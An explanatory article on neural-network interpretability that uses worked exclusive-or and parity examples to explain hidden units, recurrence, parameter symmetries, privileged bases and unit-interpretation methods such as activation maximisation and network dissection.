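# Explaining what hidden units in feed-forward and recurrent neural networks have learned

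## What is a hidden unit, and how do feed-forward and recurrent networks differ?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many small, nearly identical parts called units or neurons. Each unit turns several numbers into one, and the outputs of some units serve as inputs to others. Such networks recognise objects in photographs, transcribe speech and produce the text of chatbots. Designers choose how the units connect and collect examples of inputs with the outputs they want. A training procedure then adjusts the strength of every connection until the network's outputs are close to the wanted ones. The examples specify the inputs and the wanted outputs, but not what the units in between should compute. A large part of the research field called interpretability is finding out what those units compute after training.

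### Units and layers

A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the total through a fixed function f, the activation function:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result, a, is the unit's activation. A larger input raises the total if its weight is positive and lowers it if its weight is negative. The textbook chapter *Neural Networks and Neural Language Models* introduces three popular choices of f. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), squeezes any total z into the range from 0 to 1. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1. The rectified linear unit, or relu, leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so relu(z) = max(0, z).

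Units usually come in layers. The input layer holds the data, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and the output layer holds the result. Every layer between them is a hidden layer, and its units are hidden units. They are called hidden because the training data specify a desired output only for the last layer, as another textbook chapter, *Deep Feedforward Networks*, explains. Anyone who runs the network can still print out every hidden activation, but each one is a number without a label.

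Training examples don't specify what a hidden unit's activation should be, so networks usually learn its weights by backpropagation, which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985) demonstrated on a range of small problems in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*. The weights start at small random values. A forward pass computes the activations layer by layer up to the output. Each output unit j then gets an error signal δⱼ = (tⱼ − aⱼ) f′(zⱼ), where tⱼ is the target, aⱼ the actual activation, zⱼ the unit's total input, and f′ the slope of the activation function. A backward pass gives each hidden unit j an error signal δⱼ = f′(zⱼ) Σₖ δₖwₖⱼ, where the sum is over the units k that it feeds and wₖⱼ is the weight from unit j to unit k. Each weight wⱼᵢ then changes by η δⱼaᵢ, where η is a small constant called the learning rate. Repeated over many examples, these changes reduce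 the network's total error.

A hidden unit's role therefore depends on what reduces the error at the network's output, and also on chance. Rumelhart and colleagues point out that if all the weights started out equal, hidden units with the same connections would receive identical error signals and could never diverge. Random starting weights allow them to diverge, and a different random start may give the same role to a different unit.

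### Exclusive-or with two hidden units

Exclusive-or is the smallest standard problem that needs hidden units. The network gets two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A linear model cannot do this, because raising x₂ from 0 to 1 must raise the output when x₁ is 0 and lower it when x₁ is 1, but the model has one fixed weight for x₂. The linear model with the lowest squared error outputs 0.5 for all four input combinations. Adding a hidden layer with no activation function would not help, because a linear function of a linear function is still linear.

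Two relu units are enough. The solution in *Deep Feedforward Networks*, with weights chosen by hand, is

h₁ = relu(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

Both hidden units have a weight of 1 on each input. They differ only in their biases, 0 and −1.

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y = h₁ − 2h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

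The first unit counts the ones in the input. The second is active only when both inputs are 1, and its weight of −2 then cancels the count. The hidden layer maps the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) to the same activations, (1, 0), so the output unit receives only three distinct points, and a linear function can give them the right values.

Training rarely gives such tidy numbers. Rumelhart and colleagues first designed a solution to exclusive-or by hand, with direct connections from input to output and a single hidden unit that switched on only when both inputs were on. Then they trained a network with the same connections. After 558 passes through the four input patterns it solved the problem, but its hidden unit switched on when neither input was on. So even in a network this small, correct outputs do not determine what a hidden unit does. They taught networks exclusive-or hundreds of times and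 saw only two failures, both in a version with two hidden units and no direct connections.

### Adding a loop

The exclusive-or network is feed-forward, meaning that its connections contain no loop, so a path that follows them in the direction of the computation never returns to the unit where it started. A feed-forward network therefore keeps no trace of earlier inputs and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* mentions, gives the same output every time it gets the same input.

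A recurrent network does have loops. It takes a sequence of inputs x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, one per time step, and its hidden units at each step depend on the current input and on their own activations one step before:

hₜ = f(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ + b)

Here hₜ is the hidden state, the list of hidden activations at step t. The matrix U holds the weights from the input to the hidden units, and b holds the biases. The matrix W holds the weights from each hidden unit to every hidden unit, including itself, at the next step. The same W, U and b apply at every step. The hidden state is usually zero before the first input.

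The exclusive-or network turns into a recurrent one with a single change. Keep x₁ as the place for the current input, now written xₜ, and put the network's own previous output where x₂ used to be. Since that output was yₜ₋₁ = h₁ − 2h₂, with both activations taken from the previous step, the two hidden units become

h₁,ₜ = relu(xₜ + h₁,ₜ₋₁ − 2h₂,ₜ₋₁)

h₂,ₜ = relu(xₜ + h₁,ₜ₋₁ − 2h₂,ₜ₋₁ − 1)

and the output is again yₜ = h₁,ₜ − 2h₂,ₜ. The weights are now these:

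| | from h₁, one step earlier | from h₂, one step earlier | from the input xₜ | bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| into h₁ | 1 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| into h₂ | 1 | −2 | 1 | −1 |

The first two columns of numbers are the hidden-to-hidden matrix W. This network computes running parity. After each step, it outputs 1 if it has received an odd number of ones so far and 0 otherwise. The sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 covers every combination of previous parity and current input.

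| step t | input xₜ | previous output | h₁ | h₂ | output yₜ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The network works for sequences of any length. The previous output is always 0 or 1, so each step is one row of the exclusive-or table, and the exclusive-or of a new bit with the parity of the earlier bits is the parity of them all. The hidden states at steps 3 and 4, (2, 1) and (0, 0), are different, but both give an output of 0. The network also responds identically to later inputs after either state, because the two rows of W are the same and only h₁ − 2h₂ carries over.

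### Unrolling, and what it leaves out

Drawing a separate copy of the hidden units for each time step, and connecting each copy to the next through W, removes the loop and gives a feed-forward network with one layer per step. Every layer has the same weights and takes in the next element of the sequence. For the five inputs above, this network has five layers of two hidden units each. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) describes recurrent networks this way, as deep networks rather than cyclic ones. The idea is older than that review. Rumelhart and colleagues credit Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert with observing that, for every recurrent network, there is a feed-forward network that behaves identically over a finite period.

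Training a recurrent network also relies on unrolling. Backpropagation goes through the unrolled copies from the last step to the first and adds up the changes it computes for each weight across the copies, so that the copies keep the same weights. Researchers call this backpropagation through time, and *Neural network models and deep learning* (2019), a primer for biologists, notes that it amounts to ordinary backpropagation on the unrolled network. The procedure has to keep the activations from every step of the forward pass in memory.

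The equivalence holds only for a number of steps fixed in advance. A parity network unrolled for five steps cannot take a sixth bit, whereas the recurrent original can keep reading bits. Unrolling also makes the network larger. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (2020) states that unrolling n memory units over t steps adds (t − 1)·n nodes. The recurrent parity network needs only two units, but unrolling it adds 8 more for five steps and 1,998 for a thousand.

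A recurrent network, when unrolled, uses the same weights in every layer. *Going in circles is the way forward* (2020), a paper on recurrence in vision, considers dropping this requirement. The result is a more general feed-forward network that includes the recurrent one as a special case, so it can express everything the recurrent network can. But a feed-forward network that takes a whole sequence at once and connects every input to every hidden unit has to learn its rules separately for each position, as *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) explains. A recurrent network applies what it learned at one position to all the others, and to sequence lengths that never occurred in training.

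Feed-forward and recurrent networks can compute parity in different ways. A feed-forward network with one hidden layer can extend the exclusive-or trick to N inputs. If s is the number of ones, it needs units hₖ = relu(s − k + 1) for k from 1 to N, and the output h₁ − 2h₂ + 2h₃ − 2h₄ and so on. This takes N hidden units, which is also the minimum that Rumelhart and colleagues state for layered networks without direct connections from input to output. When they trained such a network on four inputs, it learned to count, with the number of hidden units switched on equal to the number of zeros in the input. The recurrent network keeps only one bit and flips it, so it never holds the full count. Someone who looked only at the final outputs could not tell which method a network used.

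In other tasks, the hidden state must store specific inputs until they are needed. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a recurrent network with 30 hidden units on sequences of two letters followed by four digits, where the first letter determined the first two digits and the second letter the last two. The input units stayed off after the letters, so the network had to keep the information it needed for the digits in its hidden and output units. After training on 20 sequences, it completed four of five new ones correctly, and all five in a second run from different starting weights. The researchers remarked that hidden units could solve this task by acting as simple delay lines, each holding information for a fixed time. Fixed delays can't solve a harder version in which the letters arrive at variable times. A network with 60 hidden units learned that version too, with a few more errors and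 after thousands of passes through the data.

### Simple, gated and linear recurrence

The equation for hₜ above describes a "simple recurrent network". Jeffrey Elman's 1990 version copies the hidden activations into "context units" and supplies them as extra input at the next step. Michael Jordan's 1986 version feeds back the output instead, as the parity network does. In the parity network, the output is a weighted sum of hidden activations, so one can write the loop as feedback from either the output or the hidden units.

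Simple recurrent networks have trouble learning links between distant steps. Each step of the backward pass multiplies the error signal by recurrent weights and by the slope of the activation function. If the combined factor is 0.9, about 0.00003 of the signal is left after a hundred steps; if it is 1.1, the signal grows nearly 14,000-fold. *LiteLSTM Architecture Based on Weights Sharing for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) attributes this problem to the lack of a component to keep the error flow constant, and presents gates as the solution.

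The best-known gated design is long short-term memory, or LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. It carries two lists of numbers from step to step, the hidden state hₜ and a cell state cₜ. In the form now standard, the update is

cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ

hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The forget gate fₜ, the input gate iₜ and the output gate oₜ are lists of numbers between 0 and 1. Each is a layer of sigmoid units that takes in xₜ and hₜ₋₁ and has weights of its own. The candidate gₜ comes from a similar layer with tanh in place of the sigmoid. When an entry of the forget gate is near 1 and the matching entry of the input gate is near 0, that cell keeps its value almost unchanged, and on the way back the error signal passes along the cell almost unchanged as well. When the forget gate falls to 0, the old value is gone. The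 gated recurrent unit of 2014 simplifies the design and drops the output gate. For anyone who wants to explain an LSTM, the gates mean more places to look: a cell may hold a value for many steps while the output gate keeps it out of hₜ.

State-space models instead remove the nonlinearity from the recurrence. Their basic form is hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + B xₜ, with an output C hₜ, and the nonlinear functions sit between layers. The state is then a weighted sum of past inputs, which computers can calculate for many time steps in parallel. With a single state and A = B = 1, the model counts the ones in a sequence, and a later layer would have to work out whether the count is odd. Some newer designs, including Mamba (2023), let parts of the update depend on the current input. In principle, this can make parity easy to compute if the design allows negative multipliers. A single number that starts at 1 and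 is multiplied by 1 − 2xₜ at each step changes sign whenever xₜ is 1.

### Where transformers fit

Most large language models are transformers, which do not fit neatly into either category. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long. This list starts the residual stream, a running sum that the network keeps for each position in the text. Every layer computes something from the stream and adds the result to it. After the last layer, the network converts the stream at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

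A typical layer makes two additions. An attention block brings in information from the streams at earlier positions, with weights that depend on what those streams contain. An MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron", an old name for a feed-forward network) then works on each position separately. Leaving aside a rescaling step, it replaces the stream r with

r + W₂ f(W₁r + b₁) + b₂

The entries of f(W₁r + b₁) are hidden units in the same sense as h₁ and h₂ in the exclusive-or network, which would fit into such a block unchanged. Researchers usually mean these units when they refer to the "neurons" of a language model. The entries of the residual stream are also hidden, because the training examples give no targets for them, but they are sums with no activation function. The stream resembles the hidden state of a recurrent network, except that it carries information from layer to layer instead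 of from one time step to the next, and each layer has its own weights.

A transformer has no loop within a single pass, so in that pass it is a feed-forward network, with the same number of layers however long the text is. To write more than one token, it has to run again. After each pass, the software picks a token from the output probabilities, appends it to the text and feeds the longer text back in, so the output becomes input, as in the parity network. A transformer that must give the parity of a long sequence in a single pass has to do the whole computation in its fixed number of layers, but if it writes down the running parity after each bit, it needs only one exclusive-or per token, of the new bit with the previous parity.

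In practice, the software also saves some results of the attention blocks for earlier positions to avoid recomputing them. The amount of saved data grows with the length of the text, while the hidden state of a recurrent network stays the same size.

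## Why does a hidden unit's value not reveal its meaning?

People often describe hidden units as "not directly observable". They may mean that the training data include no target values for these units, that the values have no labels, or that a particular person can't access the values.

Hidden units are called hidden because the training data gives no target values for them. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, did not count the "feature analysers" in perceptrons, an older kind of network, as true hidden units. These also sat between input and output, but people had fixed their incoming connections by hand, so the analysers did not learn.

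One network in the 1986 paper illustrates the lack of labels. It learned facts about two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian. Each of the 24 people had a separate input unit, and these units fed into six hidden units. After training, one hidden unit distinguished English from Italian people, another encoded a person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. The input did not include anyone's generation or branch. The researchers found these roles by comparing each hidden unit's 24 incoming weights with the family trees. Someone who saw only the activations would have had six numbers per person and no way to tell what they stood for.

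Reading a hidden unit's value requires the network's weights. People who use a commercial chatbot usually can't see its weights or activations because the company chooses to keep them on its own computers, though its staff don't face this obstacle. Neuroscientists can record only a small fraction of the neurons in most brains. In an artificial network, a researcher with the weights can record every unit, repeat a run exactly and overwrite any activation, but even a complete recording doesn't show what each unit represents.

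### Two networks with the same answers

A network's behaviour doesn't supply the labels either. The exclusive-or network from the previous section uses h₁ = relu(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1), with output h₁ − 2h₂. Call it the counting network, since h₁ counts the ones. A second exclusive-or network, the difference network, compares the inputs instead:

g₁ = relu(x₁ − x₂)

g₂ = relu(x₂ − x₁)

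y = g₁ + g₂

The textbook *Introduction to Engineering Mathematics and Analysis* (2023) gives this as one of infinitely many solutions.

| x₁ | x₂ | counting network (h₁, h₂) | difference network (g₁, g₂) | output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |

The counting network has the same hidden activations for (0, 1) and (1, 0), so you can't tell from them which input was on. The difference network keeps that information but has the same activations for (0, 0) and (1, 1). For the input (2, 0), the counting network outputs 0 and the difference network outputs 2. Neither output is wrong, because exclusive-or isn't defined for an input of 2.

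Training finds both solutions, and others. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, trained 1,000 networks with two relu hidden units on exclusive-or, each from a different random start. Of these, 296 met a strict criterion for success, and they fell into six types. The experiment coded the inputs as −1 and 1. Converted to 0 and 1, and leaving aside scale and a constant added to the output, 34 of the 296 are counting networks and 83 are difference networks. The most common type, with 88 networks, has one unit for "both on" and one for "neither on":

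y = 1 − relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − relu(1 − x₁ − x₂)

This network gives the same output as the counting network whenever both inputs are zero or more, including (2, 0). The two can differ only when an input is negative. For (−1, 0), the counting network outputs 0 and this one outputs −1. Extra test inputs can therefore rule out some explanations of a network, but only if the explanations differ on those inputs.

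Cognitive scientists met the same problem when they used networks as models of the mind. Berkeley, in *Connectionism Reconsidered*, illustrates it with multiplication. By his account, pocket calculators don't use the method that children learn at school. They keep halving one number, dropping remainders, and doubling the other, then add up the doubles next to odd halves. For 5 × 7, the halves are 5, 2 and 1, the doubles are 7, 14 and 28, and the answer is 7 + 28 = 35. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same answers, and strongly equivalent if they also get them in the same way. Berkeley is still hopeful, because some tasks may have few solutions, or only one. He mentions a network trained to judge logical arguments whose learned "rules" often resembled those of textbook logic. One has to look inside the network to find out whether a given task is like that.

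### Changing the units but not the function

The exclusive-or networks above produce the same output for some inputs and different outputs for others. But even two networks that produce the same output for every possible input can have different hidden activations, because some changes to the weights cancel out. Researchers call these changes symmetries.

The simplest is reordering. Swap two hidden units, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, and the output stays the same. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) proves this in one line for a network W₂f(W₁x). If P is a matrix that reorders the units, then

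W₂Pᵀ f(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀP f(W₁x) = W₂ f(W₁x)

The first step works because f acts on each unit separately, and the second because Pᵀ undoes P. "Unit 7" therefore only identifies a unit's position in one network, and unit 7 of another network need not be related to it.

The sign of a tanh unit's activation can also be flipped without changing the network's output. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the signs of a unit's incoming weights and bias reverses the sign of its activation, and reversing the signs of its outgoing weights cancels the effect. *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence* (2023) points out that the same holds for any odd activation function. A layer of ten tanh units has 3,628,800 orderings and 1,024 combinations of signs, which gives about 3.7 billion sets of weights that compute the same function. Whether a tanh unit outputs 0.9 or −0.9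 for pictures of dogs therefore depends on chance during training.

Relu allows rescaling instead, because relu(cz) = c·relu(z) for any positive c. If we multiply the incoming weights and bias of h₁ by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, its activations on the four exclusive-or inputs change from 0, 1, 1 and 2 to 0, 10, 10 and 20, but the network's output stays the same. So we can't tell whether an activation of 20 is large or small without knowing the unit's outgoing weights or its usual range.

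A layer's values can be changed far more freely without affecting the next layer when no activation function acts on each unit separately. If the values h go straight into the next weights W₂, we can replace h with Mh, for any invertible matrix M, and W₂ with W₂M⁻¹. The product is still W₂h, though each new value may be a mixture of all the old ones. Relu blocks most such mixing. For example, if two units have totals of 1 and −1 before relu, applying relu and then adding gives 1, but adding first and then applying relu gives 0.

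*Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) gives conditions under which a ReLU network's function determines its weights, except for reordering and rescaling of its hidden units. Other ReLU networks have additional symmetries, as Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) note in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*. Such identifiability results assume that we know the outputs over a continuous range of inputs, whereas real tests cover a finite number.

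Spare units give a network more ways to change its hidden values without changing its output. A unit with an outgoing weight of 0 has no effect on the output, and two identical units can replace one if their outgoing weights add up to the original's. Theiss and colleagues studied how spare units affect a common method of comparing networks with each other or with brains. Researchers tabulate how similar a layer's activations are for each pair of inputs, then correlate this table with one from the other system. With enough spare units, a ReLU network can compute the same function and still reach a correlation close to 1, or close to −1, with any such table. This holds when the test inputs are few and have many dimensions, as is usual with images.

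Theiss and colleagues also reduced the ambiguity by considering only the versions of a function with the smallest sum of squared weights. Under certain conditions, which all six types of exclusive-or network meet, these versions share a single similarity table, which weights each feature by its contribution to the output. Weight decay, a common training option that keeps shrinking the weights, pushes networks toward this smallest sum but doesn't guarantee that they reach it.

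### Privileged bases

A layer has a privileged basis if something about the network singles out its individual units from other weighted combinations of them. In a relu or tanh layer, the activation function does this because it acts on each unit separately. It therefore makes sense to ask what a single unit such as h₂ stands for. The answer may not be simple, because a network can spread one feature over many units or give one unit several roles.

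Nothing like this acts on the residual stream of a transformer, the running sum that each layer reads and adds to. Rotating the whole stream turns every entry into a mixture of the old ones. Applying the reverse rotation to the weights that read the stream cancels this, and *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) identifies normalisation, the rescaling step before those weights, as the only obstacle to this cancellation. RMSNorm, a widely used variant, divides the stream by its overall size, which a rotation doesn't change. It also multiplies each entry by a learned constant, but one can first merge these constants into the next weights. *ARO* (2026) explains that, with RMSNorm, applying the same rotation to every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream leaves the transformer's function exactly the same.

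In theory, then, there is no more reason to study entry 300 of the stream than a random direction. In trained models, however, individual entries do stand out. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), at the AI company Anthropic, provisionally attributed this to Adam, a popular training algorithm that scales the change to each weight by the recent size of that weight's error gradients. Adam therefore treats the coordinates separately, which the architecture does not. They confidently ruled out two other explanations, layer normalisation and rounding errors. A post on the forum LessWrong, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reports a more direct test. A language model with 12 million parameters, trained on simple stories, developed no privileged basis when plain gradient descent replaced Adam. The model is tiny by current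 standards, but the result fits the mathematics, and *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) repeats the explanation.

The hidden state of a simple recurrent network has a privileged basis because relu or tanh acts on every entry at every step. The symmetries of a feed-forward network still apply, but a change to a unit must also adjust the weights that carry its value to the next step. Multiplying h₁ by 10 in the parity network changes the first row of W from (1, −2) to (1, −20) and the second from (1, −2) to (0.1, −2). The input weight of h₁ rises to 10, and the output formula becomes 0.1h₁ − 2h₂.

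Albertini and Sontag showed that, under mild conditions, the outputs of a recurrent network hₜ = f(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ), with output C hₜ, determine its weights up to reordering the hidden units and flipping their signs, provided the outputs are known for all input sequences. Relu doesn't meet these conditions because its units can also be rescaled without changing the output. In a linear state-space model, hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + B xₜ with output C hₜ, any invertible matrix M can be used to replace A, B and C with MAM⁻¹, MB and CM⁻¹ without changing the output. Individual entries of the state therefore have no particular meaning unless the design restricts A, for instance to a diagonal matrix.

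If one knows only the answers to a task, recurrent networks are as ambiguous as feed-forward ones. The difference network also turns into a parity network when its previous output takes the place of x₂:

g₁,ₜ = relu(xₜ − yₜ₋₁)

g₂,ₜ = relu(yₜ₋₁ − xₜ)

| step t | input xₜ | counting network (h₁, h₂) | difference network (g₁, g₂) | output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
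| 2 | 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |

Both networks compute parity correctly for sequences of zeros and ones of any length. When the parity is odd, the difference network's state also shows whether the parity has just become odd or was already odd. The counting network's state makes this kind of distinction only when the parity is even.

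Larger recurrent networks vary too. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reports striking differences between networks that perform similarly on their training task. According to a summary from the Kempner Institute, the researchers compared the networks' behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, the paths of their hidden states over time, and their weights, using a measure that ignores how the units are numbered.

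### Three questions about a unit

Asking what a hidden unit "represents" may mean asking what it responds to, what we can decode from it, or what changes when we alter it. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024), a set of course notes, describes methods for answering each question.

To learn what a unit responds to, researchers look for the inputs that activate it most. Among the four exclusive-or inputs, only (1, 1) activates h₂ in the counting network.

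Researchers test what can be decoded from a network's activations by training a probe, a small classifier that uses them to predict some property of the input, such as whether a text is in German. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but the network may not use it. In the difference network, g₁ and g₂ show which of the two inputs is on, but both have an outgoing weight of 1, so the output is the same either way.

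To learn what a unit contributes, researchers change its activation and watch the output. Feucht and Bau describe an image classifier with a unit that responds to snow. Setting this unit to zero lowered accuracy for the class "ski resort" by 9 to 10%. In the counting network, setting h₂ to zero raises the output for (1, 1) from 0 to 2.

The three answers can differ for a single unit. If we add relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1) to the difference network as a spare third unit with an outgoing weight of 0, it has the same formula as h₂ and so the same activation on every input. It responds only to (1, 1), and it is the only unit in its network that distinguishes (1, 1) from (0, 0). But because its outgoing weight is 0, setting it to zero doesn't change the network's output.

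## What does a single unit respond to?

An exclusive-or network has only four possible inputs, so researchers can try them all to find out what a unit responds to. They can't try every possible photograph or sentence, so they either search a large collection for inputs that activate the unit or construct such inputs. They then need to describe what these inputs have in common and check the description.

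### The inputs that excite a unit most

The simplest method is to run the network on many inputs and record one unit's activation on each. A program sorts the inputs by activation and keeps the top few, and a person looks for what they share. A neuron in a transformer has one activation per token, so the program also marks the tokens with the highest activations. Many image classifiers are convolutional networks, in which a unit applies the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. Its output is a grid of numbers, called the activation map, which shows where the unit responded.

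Feucht and Bau describe a unit found this way in CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. The unit responds to Spider-Man, and its discoverers compared it to neurons in the human brain that seemed to respond to photographs, drawings and the written name of one actress. Feucht finds the comparison a little odd, because CLIP's training task requires it to extract high-level content from pictures. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* mentions a unit in a recurrent network that switched on at an opening bracket and off at the closing one.

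Top examples can mislead because things in pictures occur together. If the top pictures all show a dog with a tennis ball, as in an example from *Learned Features*, the unit may respond to the dog, the ball or both. Top examples also don't show how the unit responds to other inputs. In the counting network, where h₁ = relu(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1), the top input is (1, 1) for both units, but h₁ also responds to (0, 1) and (1, 0). If the collection did not include (1, 1), the top inputs of h₁ would be (0, 1) and (1, 0), and one might conclude that h₁ stands for "exactly one input is on".

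Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found the same problem in a language model. They collected the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in several datasets. A neuron's top sentences from one dataset often seemed to share a simple pattern, but its top sentences from another dataset suggested a different one. This is partly because each dataset covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences.

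### Measuring selectivity

A selectivity index uses all the inputs, not just the top few. Ari Morcos and colleagues (2018) adapted one from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

Here μ₁ is the unit's mean activation on the class that excites it most, and μ₂ is its mean activation on all other inputs. For a relu unit, the index runs from 0 (no preference) to 1 (no response to anything else). In the counting network, h₂ has a selectivity of 1 for "both inputs on". For h₁, μ₁ is 2 and μ₂ is 2/3, so its selectivity is 0.5. The index does not measure whether the network relies on the unit.

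*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) compares each neuron with all the others. It computes how much information a neuron's activations carry about a concept. If a share p of all neurons carry at least as much, the neuron's surprisal for that concept is −log p. Its selectivity for the concept is this surprisal divided by the sum of its surprisals for every concept on the list.

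They applied this to TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables, using emergency-department records as data and diagnostic codes as concepts. Their "neurons" were the 192 entries in the output of each of 12 layers. Most of these neurons had no clear preference for any concept. The highest selectivity was 0.73, for a neuron associated with congenital malformations. For each of four prediction tasks, they picked the neuron-concept pair that best combined surprisal and selectivity, and the result was statistically significant in two of the four.

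The selectivity score depends on how many concepts are on the list. A neuron that ranks first among the 2,304 for one concept has a surprisal of 7.74 for that concept. If it ranks in the middle for three other concepts, its selectivity is 0.79. If it ranks in the middle for twenty others, its selectivity is 0.36, even though its activations are the same. The significance test also assumes that the scores are independent. Knauer and Rodner acknowledge that this ignores dependencies between layers and between related diagnoses.

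### Constructing an input

Instead of searching a collection, one can construct an input that excites the unit. This method is known as activation maximisation, and Feucht and Bau present it through a 2009 paper by Dumitru Erhan. It keeps the network's weights fixed and looks for

x* = argmax a(x), over all x with ‖x‖ = ρ

where a(x) is the unit's activation on the input x, ‖x‖ is the length of x as a vector, and ρ is a fixed number. The search usually starts from random noise and proceeds by gradient ascent:

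x ← x + η ∇a(x)

The gradient ∇a(x) specifies how a small change to each pixel would change the activation, and η sets the step size. Backpropagation computes the gradient as it does in training, but the program changes the picture x instead of the weights. After each step, the program rescales x to length ρ.

Without a limit on the input's length, the search might never end, because wherever h₂ is active, its gradient is (1, 1) and every step raises both inputs and the activation. With the length limited to ρ = 1, the best input is x₁ = x₂ ≈ 0.71. This correctly indicates that both inputs excite the unit, although 0.71 never occurs in the exclusive-or task. The search gives the same result for h₁, which differs from h₂ only in its bias. Where a relu unit is inactive, its gradient is zero and the search can't move, so programs often maximise the total before relu.

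For pictures, a limit on length is rarely enough, because the search tends to find noise-like patterns that excite the unit but that a person can't recognise. Researchers therefore add regularisation, for example by maximising a(x) − λR(x), where R(x) is large for pictures with abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels and λ sets the penalty's strength. *Learned Features* lists other options, such as shifting, rotating or rescaling the picture before each step, or having a second network generate it so that it looks more natural. But the stronger the regularisation, the more the picture reflects the researcher's idea of a natural image.

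Erhan's pictures for a network that read handwritten digits showed lines and curves for early units and whole digits for late ones. One can also search for an image that minimises a unit's total before relu. For unit 484 in a layer of the image classifier Inception V1, the maximising image shows wheels and the minimising image shows something like eyes. The method is awkward for language models because their input consists of tokens from a fixed list, and a small step away from one token usually doesn't land on another.

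In *Don't trust your eyes*, Robert Geirhos and colleagues (2023) modified networks so that activation maximisation produced arbitrary images unrelated to how the units behaved on natural photographs. They also found that unmodified networks process images made by activation maximisation very differently from natural ones.

The exclusive-or task allows a small version of the trick. Take a unit whose activation is

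h₂ + 10 relu(x₁ − x₂ − 1)

The extra term is zero for all four inputs of the task, so of those four the unit still responds only to (1, 1). But among all inputs of length 2, its activation is highest at about (1.41, −1.41). Someone who saw only this result would conclude that the unit responds when x₁ is on and x₂ is off.

### Network dissection

With both top examples and activation maximisation, a person has to interpret the pictures. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated this step for convolutional networks. They combined several image collections into one, Broden, with labels for scenes, 584 kinds of object, 234 kinds of object part, and various materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels, so they show where a thing is. The procedure has four steps:

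1. Run the network on every picture x and record the unit's activation map.
2. Find the threshold T that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all pictures.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled picture and keep the pixels that reach T. They form the mask M(x).
4. For each concept c, compare the mask with the region L꜀(x) that has this label.

The comparison uses intersection over union:

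IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L꜀(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L꜀(x)|

where |·| counts pixels and the sums run over the pictures with labels of the relevant kind. If the mask covers 100 pixels, the labelled region covers 150 and they share 50, the score is 50/200 = 0.25. The unit takes the label of the concept with the highest score and counts as a detector if that score is above 0.04.

This is a low bar, since two regions of equal size pass if they share about 8% of their area. The best scores are much higher, and Bau and colleagues' project page shows examples such as 0.203 for a dog unit in GoogLeNet and 0.293 for a train unit in ResNet-152. Two regions of equal size score 0.203 if they share about a third of their area. The fixed threshold also limits scores. If the mask covers 0.5% of the pixels and a concept covers 5%, the score can't exceed 0.1, however well the unit tracks the concept.

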